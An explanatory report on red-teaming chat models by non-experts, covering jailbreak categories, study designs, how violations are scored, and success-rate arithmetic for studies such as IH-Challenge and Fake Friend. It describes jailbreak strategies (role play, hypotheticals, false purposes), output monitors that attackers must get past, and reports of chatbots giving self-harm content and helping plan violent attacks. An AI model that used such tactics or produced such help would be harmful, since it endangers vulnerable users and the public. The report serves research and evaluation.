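# Red-teaming of chat models by non-experts: success rates, time to first violation, and what the studies show

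## What red-teaming by non-experts involves

Red-teaming a chat model means trying to make it misbehave, mostly by typing messages to it, to find its faults. The phrase comes from computer security, where a red team plays the attacker against its own side's systems. CSET (2024), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, reported from that year's DEF CON hacker convention that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for testing a model with hostile prompts, and that people treated attacks on the surrounding software as a separate job.

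People red-team a chat model by typing messages to it, which takes no security training, so companies, universities and public bodies have recruited people who have none. Their results matter because these recruits resemble most chatbot users far more than professional attackers do. Many more people can get forbidden output if it takes an hour and some patience than if it takes a specialist's skills.

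### Why chat models refuse, and what a jailbreak is

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which does not teach it to refuse a request for burglary advice. Refusals mostly come from later training. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the version used at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. People converse with an early model that offers two replies at each turn, and they pick the more harmful one. The developers use these choices, and a separate set about helpfulness, to train a second model that scores replies. They then adjust the chat model over many rounds so that its replies score higher. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

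The two aims conflict, since a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation built to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, trace jailbreaks to this conflict. Developers tune a model both to satisfy the user and to withhold certain things, and an attacker looks for wording that gets the model to answer when it should withhold. Of the 448 jailbreak prompts that Yu and colleagues collected online, some disguise the purpose of the request, some set up a role play, some dictate the form of the answer, some tell the model to simulate a less restricted AI, and many combine these approaches. Replies also vary by chance, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt the next time.

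Some rules come from a business that builds on a model rather than from the model's developer. The business writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see, and the model should follow it even when the user asks for something else. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a paper on training OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to put the system prompt ahead of the user's requests, covers such conflicts. For example, the system prompt might tell the model to protect a PIN that the user tries to extract. Revealing the PIN is a violation because it breaks the instruction, even though the PIN itself is harmless.

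### Bare models and deployed products

A bare model's only protection is its training, while a deployed product adds further safeguards. *IH-Challenge* tests several simple ones. The operator can repeat its instruction after the user's message, so that the model reads it last. It can generate four replies and have a second model choose the one that best follows the rules. Or it can run an output monitor, a second model that reads the conversation and the reply and checks for a breach. In the paper's test with human attackers, an attack failed if the monitor caught it, even if the chat model had already broken the rules. An attack that works on the bare model can therefore fail against the product.

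Products can also have faults that the model alone lacks, because they add their own documents, tools and features. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes current practice for concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting what emerges from interactions between models, users and their surroundings.

A provider can also monitor what a customer asks over days or weeks and close the account, which does not stop the first jailbreak but may prevent later ones. A study that gives people an hour on a test interface cannot measure the effect of this monitoring. Even a successful jailbreak of a product with all its filters running does not show how long a real customer could have kept going.

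Much of the published work tests research models, which a laboratory builds for study and does not sell. Ganguli and colleagues used twelve of them, in three sizes with four levels of safety treatment. In this report, "the target" is the exact system under test, meaning the model version and any system prompt, filters and interface that came with it.

### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert participant is a person with no training or regular practice in attacking AI systems. Non-experts may still know the subject they ask the model about, which helps them frame questions and notice wrong answers. They may also use chatbots every day and have a feel for what a model will refuse and how far rephrasing helps. Neither makes them experts in this sense, but studies should report both when describing their participants.

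Some awkward cases show where the definition holds and where it creaks.

Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots*, a report from DEF CON 2023, features Ben Bowman, a cybersecurity student who said he was using AI for the first time. He is a non-expert by the definition, but this is the least comfortable of the four classifications, since someone who studies how to break software has surely learned to look for cases a rule doesn't cover. A study that recruits at a hacker convention should be read with the difference between people like Bowman and ordinary users in mind.

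A doctor with no background in attacking AI is a non-expert in that field but an expert in medicine. She may be no better than anyone else at getting past a refusal, but much better at telling whether the resulting advice would hurt a patient. Lived experience also counts as expertise. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Experimental Publics* describes a growing view that technology companies' employees should not be the only people who decide how AI systems may behave, and organisers who hold that view recruit people for their life experience.

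The 127 American remote workers in *IH-Challenge* had qualifications ranging from high-school diplomas to doctorates, and about half held bachelor's degrees. A doctorate is not evidence of skill at attacking AI, so a worker with one still starts as a non-expert. If she red-teams for pay every week, she gains regular practice and stops being a non-expert, even if her qualifications stay the same. Ganguli and colleagues let workers return for as many jobs as they chose, so one dataset can include the same person's work from before and after she stopped being a non-expert.

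The last case is a student who rates their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 6 out of 10. In a user study with 92 participants, Yu and colleagues put people who rated themselves 6 or higher in an "Expert" group and everyone else in a "Novice" group. But a 6 may reflect only confidence or a few evenings on a forum, so in this report the student is a non-expert unless they have trained or practised. All the participants, including the novices, had used ChatGPT before.

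### A session from start to finish

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, and two exercises that test the same system for the same sort of harm may differ on almost all of them. No session is typical, but Ganguli and colleagues documented theirs in unusual detail, so it is a good base for comparison.

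Researchers recruited 324 American workers, nearly all through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker first read a warning about upsetting content and was encouraged to choose topics within their own tolerance. The goal was to make an AI assistant say obnoxious, offensive and harmful things. The instructions gave a few sample topics, discouraged obvious profanity and limited each attack to a single topic. Workers had to write a short note on their plan before beginning.

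Some organisers leave the goal very open, while others fix it tightly. Yu and colleagues gave every participant the same forbidden request, while each worker in *IH-Challenge* received ten assignments, each pairing one target with one of nineteen types of goal. With an open goal, participants find faults that nobody thought to list, but they can also drift towards whatever is easy. A fixed goal lets organisers compare participants, but they learn only about that goal.

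Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which one they had. The interface showed two replies at every turn, and the worker chose the worse one. The researchers wanted these choices as training data, but they note that seeing two replies also gives the worker twice as many chances to catch a bad one as an ordinary user would have.

Feedback is what the participant learns during the attempt. Often it is only the model's reply, though an attentive person can learn a lot from that. Some organisers provide more: the instructions from KAIST, a Korean university, reprinted by Feffer and colleagues, come with a strategy card for anyone who gets stuck, and public contests may display a ranking. *IH-Challenge* separates static attacks, which researchers collect once and replay against a new model, from adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees each failure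 and revises. Adaptive attacks are closer to what a determined person does at home.

Every session also needs a stopping rule. Ganguli and colleagues asked for about four turns per conversation and five conversations per job. Contestants at DEF CON 2023 had 50 minutes. Yu and colleagues set no limit on tries and let people leave whenever they liked, so the results depended on patience as well as skill. When someone stops without succeeding, nobody knows how much longer success would have taken, a problem statisticians call censoring.

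The participant, a group of annotators, a computer program or another model may then judge whether a reply broke the rule. Ganguli and colleagues had the workers rate their own success from 0 to 4. The goals in *IH-Challenge* are simple enough for a program to check. In the pilot evaluation by NIST (2025), the American standards institute, red-teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, and annotators read the dialogues separately.

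The way participants are paid affects how they work. Ganguli and colleagues paid their Mechanical Turk workers a flat $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, which rewards finishing. *IH-Challenge* paid a base rate plus a bounty. Each pairing of target and goal had a pot of $30 per assigned worker, usually $510 for seventeen workers, and those who succeeded split it, so a lone winner would get the whole pot and seventeen winners would get $30 each. This makes hard goals worth the effort and gives workers a reason to keep a good trick to themselves. The researchers wanted this because shared tricks would exaggerate what individuals can do.

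### Attempts, conversations, tasks and people

An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by a total, commonly the number of attempts, conversations, tasks or people. An attempt is one submission to the target that a judge marks as a success or a failure. A conversation is one continuous exchange, from a blank window to its close. A task is one assigned goal that one participant pursues against one target, usually over many attempts. Each person counts once, however many tasks they take on.

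The same results can give different success rates depending on whether they are counted per attempt, conversation, task or person. Suppose four people each take two tasks, open three conversations per task and make two attempts per conversation, for a total of eight tasks, 24 conversations and 48 attempts. One person succeeds once on each of her tasks, another succeeds once on one of his, and the other two never succeed. The success rate is about 6% per attempt (3 in 48), 12.5% per conversation, 37.5% per task and 50% per person.

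Published studies use terms such as "task" and "attempt" inconsistently. Ganguli and colleagues call a set of five conversations a task, while NIST uses the word for the scenario in which testing takes place. An attempt can also include more than one message. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a user study with people targeted by stereotypes, one attack could take from 1 to 26 turns.

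### Kinds of study

Paid crowd work hires many people online for short jobs. It produces attacks in bulk, often as material for training safer models.

Public events admit a wider range of people and aim to find as many different kinds of fault as possible. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 national exercise that was open to any American resident aged 18 or over and enrolled 457 people. The organisers chose the team for a later in-person round from the thirty top scorers, so that team was not a representative sample of the entrants or the public.

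Controlled user studies are smaller. Researchers keep the request and the target model fixed and vary one or two things, such as the participants' experience or the help they get, to learn what makes a difference.

In online games such as Gandalf and Tensor Trust, players attack a model as a puzzle, for example by trying to get it to reveal a password. They play for fun, and other researchers reuse their attacks as tests. Prize contests offer money and encourage entrants to attack the hardest targets. These contests attract skilled people, and Feffer and colleagues interpret the instructions for one large contest as written for entrants who already know how to break AI agents.

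Some testers use an application as ordinary users would, without attacking it. NIST calls this field testing and ran it alongside red-teaming on the same kinds of application. One application answered questions about television series. NIST instructed red-teamers to make it reveal plot twists and field testers to learn about a series without having it spoiled. A spoiler is a fault in both tests, but red-teaming shows that someone can cause it, while field testing starts to show how often ordinary viewers would encounter it.

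Finding faults and measuring how common they are require different study designs. A researcher looking for faults can recruit the cleverest people available, direct them to where trouble seems likely and treat a single success as enough. Measuring frequency requires defining which users and requests the rate should cover, sampling them fairly and carefully counting the sessions in which nothing went wrong as well. Red-teaming exercises can produce a rate without an estimand, the real-world quantity that the rate is meant to estimate. In 2024, CSET still listed what red-teaming actually measures among its open questions. Entrants at DEF CON that year had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to produce a bad output, but this measures how reliable one attack is, not how many people would think of it.

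A paid crowd of non-specialists does not necessarily represent the public. Ganguli and colleagues surveyed their workers and found that 66% had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9% in the census figures the paper cites.

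## What counts as a policy violation, and who decides

A success rate depends on which rule the researchers chose and who decided whether a reply broke it. Most of the rules that AI companies publish govern what users do rather than what models say.

### From a written rule to a yes-or-no test

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, prohibit customers from using its services for terrorism, weapons development and the promotion or facilitation of self-harm, among other things. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* likewise applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products. A user who asks for bomb-making instructions may well have broken the policy even if the chatbot refuses, but as a red-teaming attempt the request has failed.

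In red-teaming, only a breach of the rules for the model's behavior counts as a violation, and those rules are separate from the rules for users. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) binds users, while its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* describe what the chatbot should avoid producing. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to the Gemini guidelines is its Model Spec. *Fake Friend* (2025), a study of ChatGPT by the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate, applied both kinds of rule. Its researchers concluded that their own prompts broke OpenAI's usage policies and that ChatGPT's replies broke the Model Spec.

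Even a rule about outputs has to be made more specific before anyone can score with it. The Gemini guidelines rule out content that enables dangerous activities, such as instructions for buying illegal drugs. If a reply only names the general kind of website where people buy drugs and warns against it, a judge has to decide whether that amounts to instructions, whether the warning changes anything, and whether to read the reply alone or with the earlier conversation. Google also takes educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses into account, so the judge has to assess the purpose too. Judges need written answers to these questions to apply the same test.

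Researchers can also write their own rule. "Fake Friend" labelled an answer harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. This definition is easier to apply than a company policy and probably broader, since accurate information about alcohol might meet it without breaking any provider's rule.

The providers also count the testing itself as a violation. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, and Anthropic bans jailbreaking without its authorisation. An uninvited red-teamer therefore breaks the rules on the first attempt, however the model responds. A refusal does not prove that the request was forbidden, and Anthropic notes that triggering one of its real-time blocks does not by itself indicate a violation.

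Companies also revise these documents. OpenAI's October 2026 update clarified protections for teenagers, among other changes, so researchers who score replies against "OpenAI's policy" need to specify the version.

### Four results that studies call success

The most familiar kind of success is forbidden content, such as working instructions for a weapon. All three companies' rules cover it.

Some studies count a biased answer as a violation. The Gemini guidelines bar statements that advocate discrimination based on a legally protected characteristic or call protected groups inferior, and Anthropic forbids users to promote discriminatory practices. These rules cover open hatred but fit poorly when a chatbot merely rates people with clear skin as more trustworthy than people with acne. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate rules for employment decisions that would apply to an employer who hired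 based on such ratings, but those rules concern the employer's conduct.

A false statement is only sometimes a policy violation. Google's guidelines for Gemini cover inaccuracies that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, and Anthropic's rules on disinformation concern users who create or spread it. A chatbot that gives a curious user the wrong date for a battle breaks neither, so DEF CON contestants who got a model to state a false fact had not necessarily found a violation.

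The last kind of violation is a broken instruction, such as leaking the PIN in *IH-Challenge*. Anthropic's ban on prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override a model's instructions, might cover the user's attempt, but no provider's list of forbidden content includes the PIN itself. A high rate of leaked secrets is a problem for a company that relies on system prompts, but it is weak evidence about how readily the same model would explain how to make a nerve agent.

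### Scoring a reply

The simplest scoring is yes or no, while graded scoring measures how much the reply gave away. Suppose a judge scores ten replies from 0 for a refusal to 4 for complete, usable instructions, and the scores are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. If any score above 0 counts as success, the success rate is 70%. If success requires a 3 or better, it is 20%. The average score of 1.4 doesn't show that one reply scored a 4, and that reply might be the only one that matters.

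Some published results give a pass or fail for each model instead of each reply. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five AI models failed a safety test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. That figure depends on the pass mark for the whole test as well as on how each reply was scored, and it does not mean that three in five requests succeeded.

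Replies that combine a warning with harmful advice are hard to score yes or no. Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of the "Fake Friend" conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave a detailed, personalised plan (PBS, 2025). The Center's researchers recorded warnings separately and still counted a harmful answer as harmful when it included one. This is sensible when the plan is complete, but more debatable when the warning takes up most of the reply.

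### Who judges

Participants who judge their own attempts know what they were trying to get and can rate the result immediately, but they may be inclined to claim success to earn a bounty or points. Ganguli and colleagues relied on this kind of self-rating, which takes little extra effort but lets each worker apply their own standard.

Separate annotators have less at stake, but they may not know the subject. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that personal biases and gaps in knowledge make human raters inconsistent, and that even biosecurity specialists disagree about how much danger AI adds. In "Fake Friend", the Center's researchers did the labelling by hand. A second researcher checked the work, and the team settled disagreements in discussion with a third. The procedure is decent, but all the judges worked for an organisation that campaigns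 to regulate these products, and the method section doesn't report how often they disagreed.

Any judge's errors shift the measured success rate. A computer program is the best judge of whether a reply contains a particular PIN, but it is close to useless for deciding whether medical advice is dangerous. Another language model can read thousands of free-form replies cheaply, but it may mistake an alarming tone for dangerous content or count a confidently worded recipe that would not work as a violation. It will also tend to repeat the same mistake across the whole dataset.

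Providers also judge violations, but they do so to make decisions about accounts. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* enforcement page describes using automated systems and human review to look for signs of misuse. OpenAI took no action against the "Fake Friend" accounts, but that does not settle whether the replies broke a rule.

### Hard cases

A chatbot asked which household products are poisonous might give a helpline number and suggest locking the cleaning cupboard. A judge who scores this harmless reply will record no violation, but an automatic filter that reacts to the alarming question may record one. In one "Fake Friend" conversation, ChatGPT flagged a question about self-harm as a possible policy violation, then answered it several minutes later. Because the flag applied to the question, counting flags would have been a poor way to count harmful answers.

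A model may agree to help with a weapon but offer only generalities that anyone could have guessed. Researchers testing whether safety training held will count this as a success for the attacker because the model did not refuse, while those who care about usable information will not. Both positions are reasonable, provided that the study states which one it takes. A detailed but wrong answer is harder to classify, because only a judge who knows the subject will notice the error.

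If a character in a story explains a chemical synthesis that would work in reality, the plot does not make it less dangerous. A fair test is to remove the story and judge what remains. Company policies only partly settle how to treat fiction. Google may make exceptions for artistic purposes, while Anthropic's explicit protection for disclosed fiction appears in its rule on impersonation, and its child-safety rules also apply to fictional settings. The test fails when the writing itself is harmful. For example, the Center counted the farewell notes that ChatGPT wrote for a simulated suicidal teenager as harmful, although they contain no instructions.

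### Attacks and plain requests

A plain request asks for prohibited content outright, while an attack adds something meant to get past a refusal, such as a false purpose, an assumed role or a misleading premise. The "Fake Friend" researchers mostly asked direct questions. When ChatGPT refused, they claimed the answer was for a friend or a presentation, which is a very mild attack.

If a plain request produces a violation, the asker did not have to overcome a refusal. The result is evidence of a missing safeguard, and a study that counts such cases together with jailbreaks will overstate its participants' skill as attackers.

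Penn State's "Bias-a-Thon" is an example of how the definition of a violation can depend on who decides. *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* describes the competition, in which 52 people tried to get biased answers from generative AI systems. They submitted screenshots of 75 prompts and the responses, from eight models, and explained what bias or stereotype they saw in each. The researchers interviewed some of the entrants over Zoom and used their views to settle on a working definition of bias, which covered missing representation, stereotypes and prejudice, and unjustified preferences between groups.

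The researchers then ran the contest prompts on several language models and found that 53 of the prompts gave reproducible results. By "reproducible" they meant that different models responded similarly, not that one model gave the same answer every time. A prompt that reliably exposed a fault in only one chatbot could therefore have been excluded.

The biases fell into eight categories, including gender, age, disability, language and politics. Entrants used seven strategies:

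- asking the model to take on a role
- setting up a hypothetical situation
- asking about niche topics that the entrant knew well
- asking leading questions about controversial subjects
- probing for bias about under-represented groups
- supplying false information
- presenting the request as research

Some of these resemble jailbreaks, while others are shrewd questions. The winning entry showed that the models favored conventionally good-looking people. They rated people with clear skin as more trustworthy than people with acne, and people with high cheekbones as more employable than people with low ones.

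Penn State's headline claim is that lay intuition worked as well as expert technical methods, such as pasting in strings of characters computed by an algorithm. The contest figures cannot be used to compare success rates, because entrants chose what to submit and nobody counted the prompts they discarded. The 71% figure (53 of 75) is the share of chosen entries that carried over to other models. The data would look the same for someone who found one biased answer after two prompts and someone who needed two hundred. A fair comparison would also need a group using technical attacks on the same models, with the same goals and a full count of attempts.

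The choice of bias as the goal also matters because algorithmic strings are meant to break refusals, and a chatbot may not refuse when someone asks which of two faces looks more employable. In that case, an ordinary question can work as well as a technical attack. The contest does support the narrower but still useful claim that people without technical training found biases that recurred across models, including one that the organisers regarded as new.

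### Researchers posing as ordinary users

Campaigners, journalists and government investigators have tested consumer chatbots by posing as members of the public. They used the deployed products, with whatever filters the companies had switched on. Unlike ordinary users, though, they know what they are looking for, and they keep going after a frightened or bored teenager might have stopped.

For "Fake Friend", researchers registered three ChatGPT accounts in July 2025 as 13-year-olds in the United States. One persona was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight and one wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. Each had a list of 20 prompts and up to two hours of conversation on the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, a model released in 2024 and since retired. The researchers also followed ChatGPT's suggestions for what to ask next when they thought these might lead to new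 harmful content.

The first harmful reply on the Center's timeline came within 2 minutes of registration for the self-harm and drugs personas and within 20 minutes for the eating-disorder persona. The most serious self-harm material came after 65 and 72 minutes. These times depend partly on the order in which the researchers asked their questions.

The team also sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, which lets software developers use a model without the ChatGPT app. The researchers labelled 638 of the 1,200 replies harmful, or 53%. That figure has been widely quoted, but the method section reports that only 36 of the 60 prompts produced any harmful replies. Of the 720 replies to those 36 prompts, about 89% were harmful. Chance therefore played a modest part, and the 53% mostly reflects which questions were on the list, which ranged from requests about lethal methods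 to a question about how skin heals.

In the ChatGPT app, 45 of the same 60 prompts (75%) drew a harmful reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that hidden instructions or settings in the app may make the model more compliant. Other possible explanations are that questions in the app came in the middle of a conversation on the same theme, and that the researchers could answer a refusal with an excuse.

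The Center's next large test, *Killer Apps* (2026), was a joint project with CNN on violent attacks. The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* reports that researchers tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025 on 18 scenarios, half set in the United States and half in Ireland. The scenarios included school shootings, assassinations and bombings. According to Antena 3's *Investigație CNN*, the researchers posed as two teenagers and asked four questions in order. They began with signs of mental distress, moved on to past acts of violence and finished with specific questions about targets and weapons. The headline rates refer to the last two stages.

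This is almost the reverse of a jailbreak, because these personas advertised a bad purpose instead of hiding it. Eight of the ten chatbots still helped in more than half of their responses. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the worst two were Perplexity, which helped in 100% of responses, and Meta AI, which helped in 97%. HuffPost Greece's *Έρευνα* reports that Snapchat's My AI refused 54% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 68%. Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of responses. If both of Claude's figures count the same replies, it sometimes argued against violence without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss.

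Much of the help was information that is harmless by itself, such as a politician's public office address or the kind of advice about rifles that hunters ask for every day. The earlier messages made the answers objectionable, so the judges had to read the whole conversation. Encouragement was counted separately from assistance. Character.AI, an app for talking to role-played characters, actively encouraged violence in seven instances and also helped with the planning in six of them.

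Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union website, cites Claude's refusals as proof that effective guardrails are technically possible. The refusals do show that a deployed chatbot can turn down most such requests. Researchers would need to ask Claude the same final questions in innocent conversations to find out whether it recognises bad intent or tends to refuse questions about rifles whatever the intent.

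The companies mostly replied that the results were out of date. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Meta told CNN it had taken steps to fix the problem, while Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests. This may be true, but only repeating the test would show whether the new models do better.

A later government test suggests that the problem persisted. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that investigators posing as ordinary users got all four to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. They needed less than half a day, according to *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings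 as guardrails fail* (Raw Story, 2026). This is consistent with Claude's fairly high refusal rate a few months earlier, because a chatbot can refuse most requests and still eventually comply when someone keeps trying, and the investigators needed only one success with each. The half-day figure is an upper limit on the effort involved and doesn't show how many attempts failed.

### Why a forbidden answer does not prove that anyone gained by it

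All these tests stop when the chatbot produces the forbidden reply. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the tests therefore don't measure what matters most for public safety, which is whether a person could do more harm with the reply than without it. They call this difference "harmful capability uplift". Someone who gets a list of chemicals from a chatbot might have found the same information with a search engine, or may be unable to use it.

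One proposal for measuring uplift uses at least three conditions. People attempt a task with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI attempts it alone, and people attempt it with the AI's help. The uplift ratio is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference. The AI-only condition shows whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer.

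The uplift ratio can differ widely from the attack success rate, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 20 of 100 people complete a task with web search, and 22 of another 100 complete it with a chatbot. The uplift ratio is 1.1, even if the chatbot gave forbidden content to all 100 of its users, a per-person attack success rate of 100%. Now suppose only 2 of 100 people complete the task with web search, and 10 of another 100 complete it with a chatbot that refused 85 of its 100 users throughout. The attack success rate is 15%, but the uplift ratio is 5.

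The ratio also has weaknesses. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the system has made a new capability possible. In a small study, one lucky participant with AI could trigger that warning. Researchers also cannot ask volunteers to build real weapons, so they have to use safe stand-in tasks and show that performance on those predicts performance on the dangerous ones.

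Antena 3 reports that a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three pupils at his school in May 2025 after researching the attack on ChatGPT for almost four months, according to court documents that CNN obtained. The case is evidence that an attacker used a chatbot at length while preparing, but it does not establish what he would have done, or how well, with a search engine, so a comparison is still needed.

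Uplift also suits attack planning better than the harms in "Fake Friend". A chatbot may harm a depressed 13-year-old by encouraging her or making an idea feel normal, without giving her any ability she lacked. The relevant comparison is with whatever she would have found otherwise, which might be a helpline, a friend or a forum worse than the chatbot. Researchers could not ethically test this by exposing vulnerable children to such replies.

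## Success per attempt, per task and per person

After a judge has marked every reply, the researchers must choose whether to report success per attempt, per task or per person. Depending on that choice, the same replies can give a success rate of under 2% or nearly 60%.

### Three formulas for the same sessions

For each task, let n be the number of attempts and s the number that succeeded. With T tasks and P people:

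- Success per attempt = (sum of s over all tasks) ÷ (sum of n over all tasks)
- Success per task = (number of tasks where s is at least 1) ÷ T
- Success per person = (number of people with at least one successful task) ÷ P

The per-attempt rate weights every attempt equally, so the people who make the most attempts influence it the most. The per-task rate counts a success the same whether it came on the first attempt or the hundredth. The per-person rate tends to rise when organisers set more tasks, because each person has more chances to succeed at least once.

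*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) provides enough data to calculate success per attempt, per task and per person from one set of logs. The logs cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free practice site where people attack language models set up with secrets or rules to protect. The figures are dated, since the logs run from February 2024 to March 2025, and they don't describe non-experts, because the site caters to security researchers, a few of whom automated their attacks. Users succeeded on 1.97% of attempts. If each challenge a user attempted counts as one task, users eventually solved 48.79% of tasks, and 58.9% of users solved at least one.

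A few heavy users and hard challenges lower the per-attempt success rate. The median user made 18 attempts, while the busiest made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total. One very hard challenge received 55,201 attempts, of which about 0.03% succeeded. Excluding it would raise the per-attempt rate from 1.97% to about 2.6%.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 464 people of mixed experience attacked AI agents, models that can use tools such as email or a code editor. Competitors could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Their 8,648 successes come to 3.2% of 271,588 tries, or 12.8% of 67,634 submissions. The per-attempt rate is 12.8% if only judged submissions count as attempts, but 3.2% is a better guide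 to the work involved because people could hold back tries that had obviously failed.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* counted a whole conversation as one attempt. Its 20 participants made 82 attempts and succeeded in 52, or 63%. The average attempt took 6.7 turns, so counting every turn as an attempt would cut the rate to between 9% and 10%.

With enough people, the success rate can also reach 100% when it is counted across all participants together. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a 2025 contest in which nearly 2,000 competitors attacked 22 models running as agents in simulated workplaces. They succeeded in about 3.4% of 1.8 million attempts and 12.7% of sessions, but they eventually got every model to produce every behaviour the organisers had listed. The 100% figure means that at least one competitor succeeded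 for each model and behaviour, given a month and a prize pool of $171,800.

### OpenAI's test with 127 remote workers

*IH-Challenge* reports human testers' success rates per attempt and per task for the same sessions. The study assigned each of its 127 remote workers ten combinations of a target and a task type, never giving a worker the same task type twice. Workers who beat a combination split its bounty, which was usually $510.

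The workers faced three targets. The first was GPT-5-Mini on its own. The second was GPT-5-Mini-R, a version that the researchers had trained to prioritize the system prompt. The third was GPT-5-Mini-R with a second copy of the same model monitoring its output. OpenAI's March 2026 announcement of the work, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs*, describes GPT-5-Mini-R as an internal model, which places it among the research models.

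| Target | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.84 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 265 | 52.39 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with output monitor | 268 | 43.08 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The per-task percentages correspond to 98, 31 and 19 tasks won. Workers beat GPT-5-Mini in more than a third of their tasks, although a reader who saw only the last column might think it was nearly secure.

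Workers made about 60% more attempts per task against GPT-5-Mini-R than against GPT-5-Mini, which the researchers interpret as extra dedication. The bounty gave workers a reason to try harder, because at the average success rates, about six of seventeen would beat GPT-5-Mini and earn roughly $85 each, while two would beat GPT-5-Mini-R and earn about $255 each. Another possible explanation is that if workers stop once they win, a target they beat less often will receive more attempts. Neither explains why attempts per task fell to 43.08 when the monitor made the target even harder, though perhaps more people gave up.

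The table covers 804 tasks, but 127 people with ten assignments each should have produced 1,270. Seventeen workers on each combination of the three targets and nineteen task types would have produced 969. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If workers abandoned the missing tasks after failing, the published rates are too high. In the worst case, with all 466 tasks missing from the 1,270 counted as failures and split evenly between the targets, the rates would drop to about 23%, 7% and 4%, but the order of the targets would stay the same.

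The paper reports no per-person success rate, and one can't be calculated from the table. Workers succeeded on 148 tasks in total. Nearly all of those successes could have come from 15 people, about 12% of the workforce, who each succeeded on all ten of their tasks, or every one of the 127 workers could have had at least one. If each task were an independent draw at the average rate, with about six tasks per person, roughly 72% of workers would have succeeded at least once. That last figure is only an illustration, because people surely differ in skill.

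### Predicting task success from attempt success

The per-attempt and per-task rates ought to be related, and a short calculation shows how. Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of success, whatever happened on the attempts before it. Each attempt then fails with chance 1 − p, and n attempts in a row all fail with chance (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

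For GPT-5-Mini, p is 0.015 and n is 32.84. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.985^32.84, or about 0.61, so the formula predicts success on about 39% of tasks. The workers succeeded on 36.2%. For GPT-5-Mini-R alone, the formula predicts about 19%, and the workers succeeded on 11.7%. For the target with the monitor, it predicts about 8%, and they succeeded on 7.1%. The prediction is fairly close for GPT-5-Mini and for the target with the monitor, but much too high for GPT-5-Mini-R alone.

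Rounding matters a lot when the per-attempt rates are this small. A published 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which puts the prediction for the monitored target between 6% and 10%, so there may be no gap. For GPT-5-Mini-R, accounting for rounding in the same way gives a prediction of 17% to 21%, still far above 11.7%.

A better explanation is that tasks and people both vary. For example, 15% of the tasks against GPT-5-Mini-R might be winnable by the person attempting them, with a 2.7% chance on each attempt, and the rest impossible for that person. The overall per-attempt rate would still be 0.4%, but workers would win only about 11% of tasks. Extra attempts on the winnable tasks would mostly go to people who would have succeeded anyway, and extra attempts on the others would achieve nothing. Many other mixtures would fit the data equally well.

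*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) works out the general case, using data from automated attacks that repeatedly tried 159 harmful requests on several models, all from before 2025. For any single request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with more attempts, as the formula requires. The average across all requests usually shrank far more slowly, because the easy requests succeeded early and the rest almost never did. If the chances of success are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, doubling an already large number of attempts only halves the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. For one request with a fixed chance of success, doubling the attempts squares the chance that they all fail, so 10% becomes 1%. The exception was a small Llama model that complied with every request within the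 allotted attempts, so it had no very hard requests to slow the average down.

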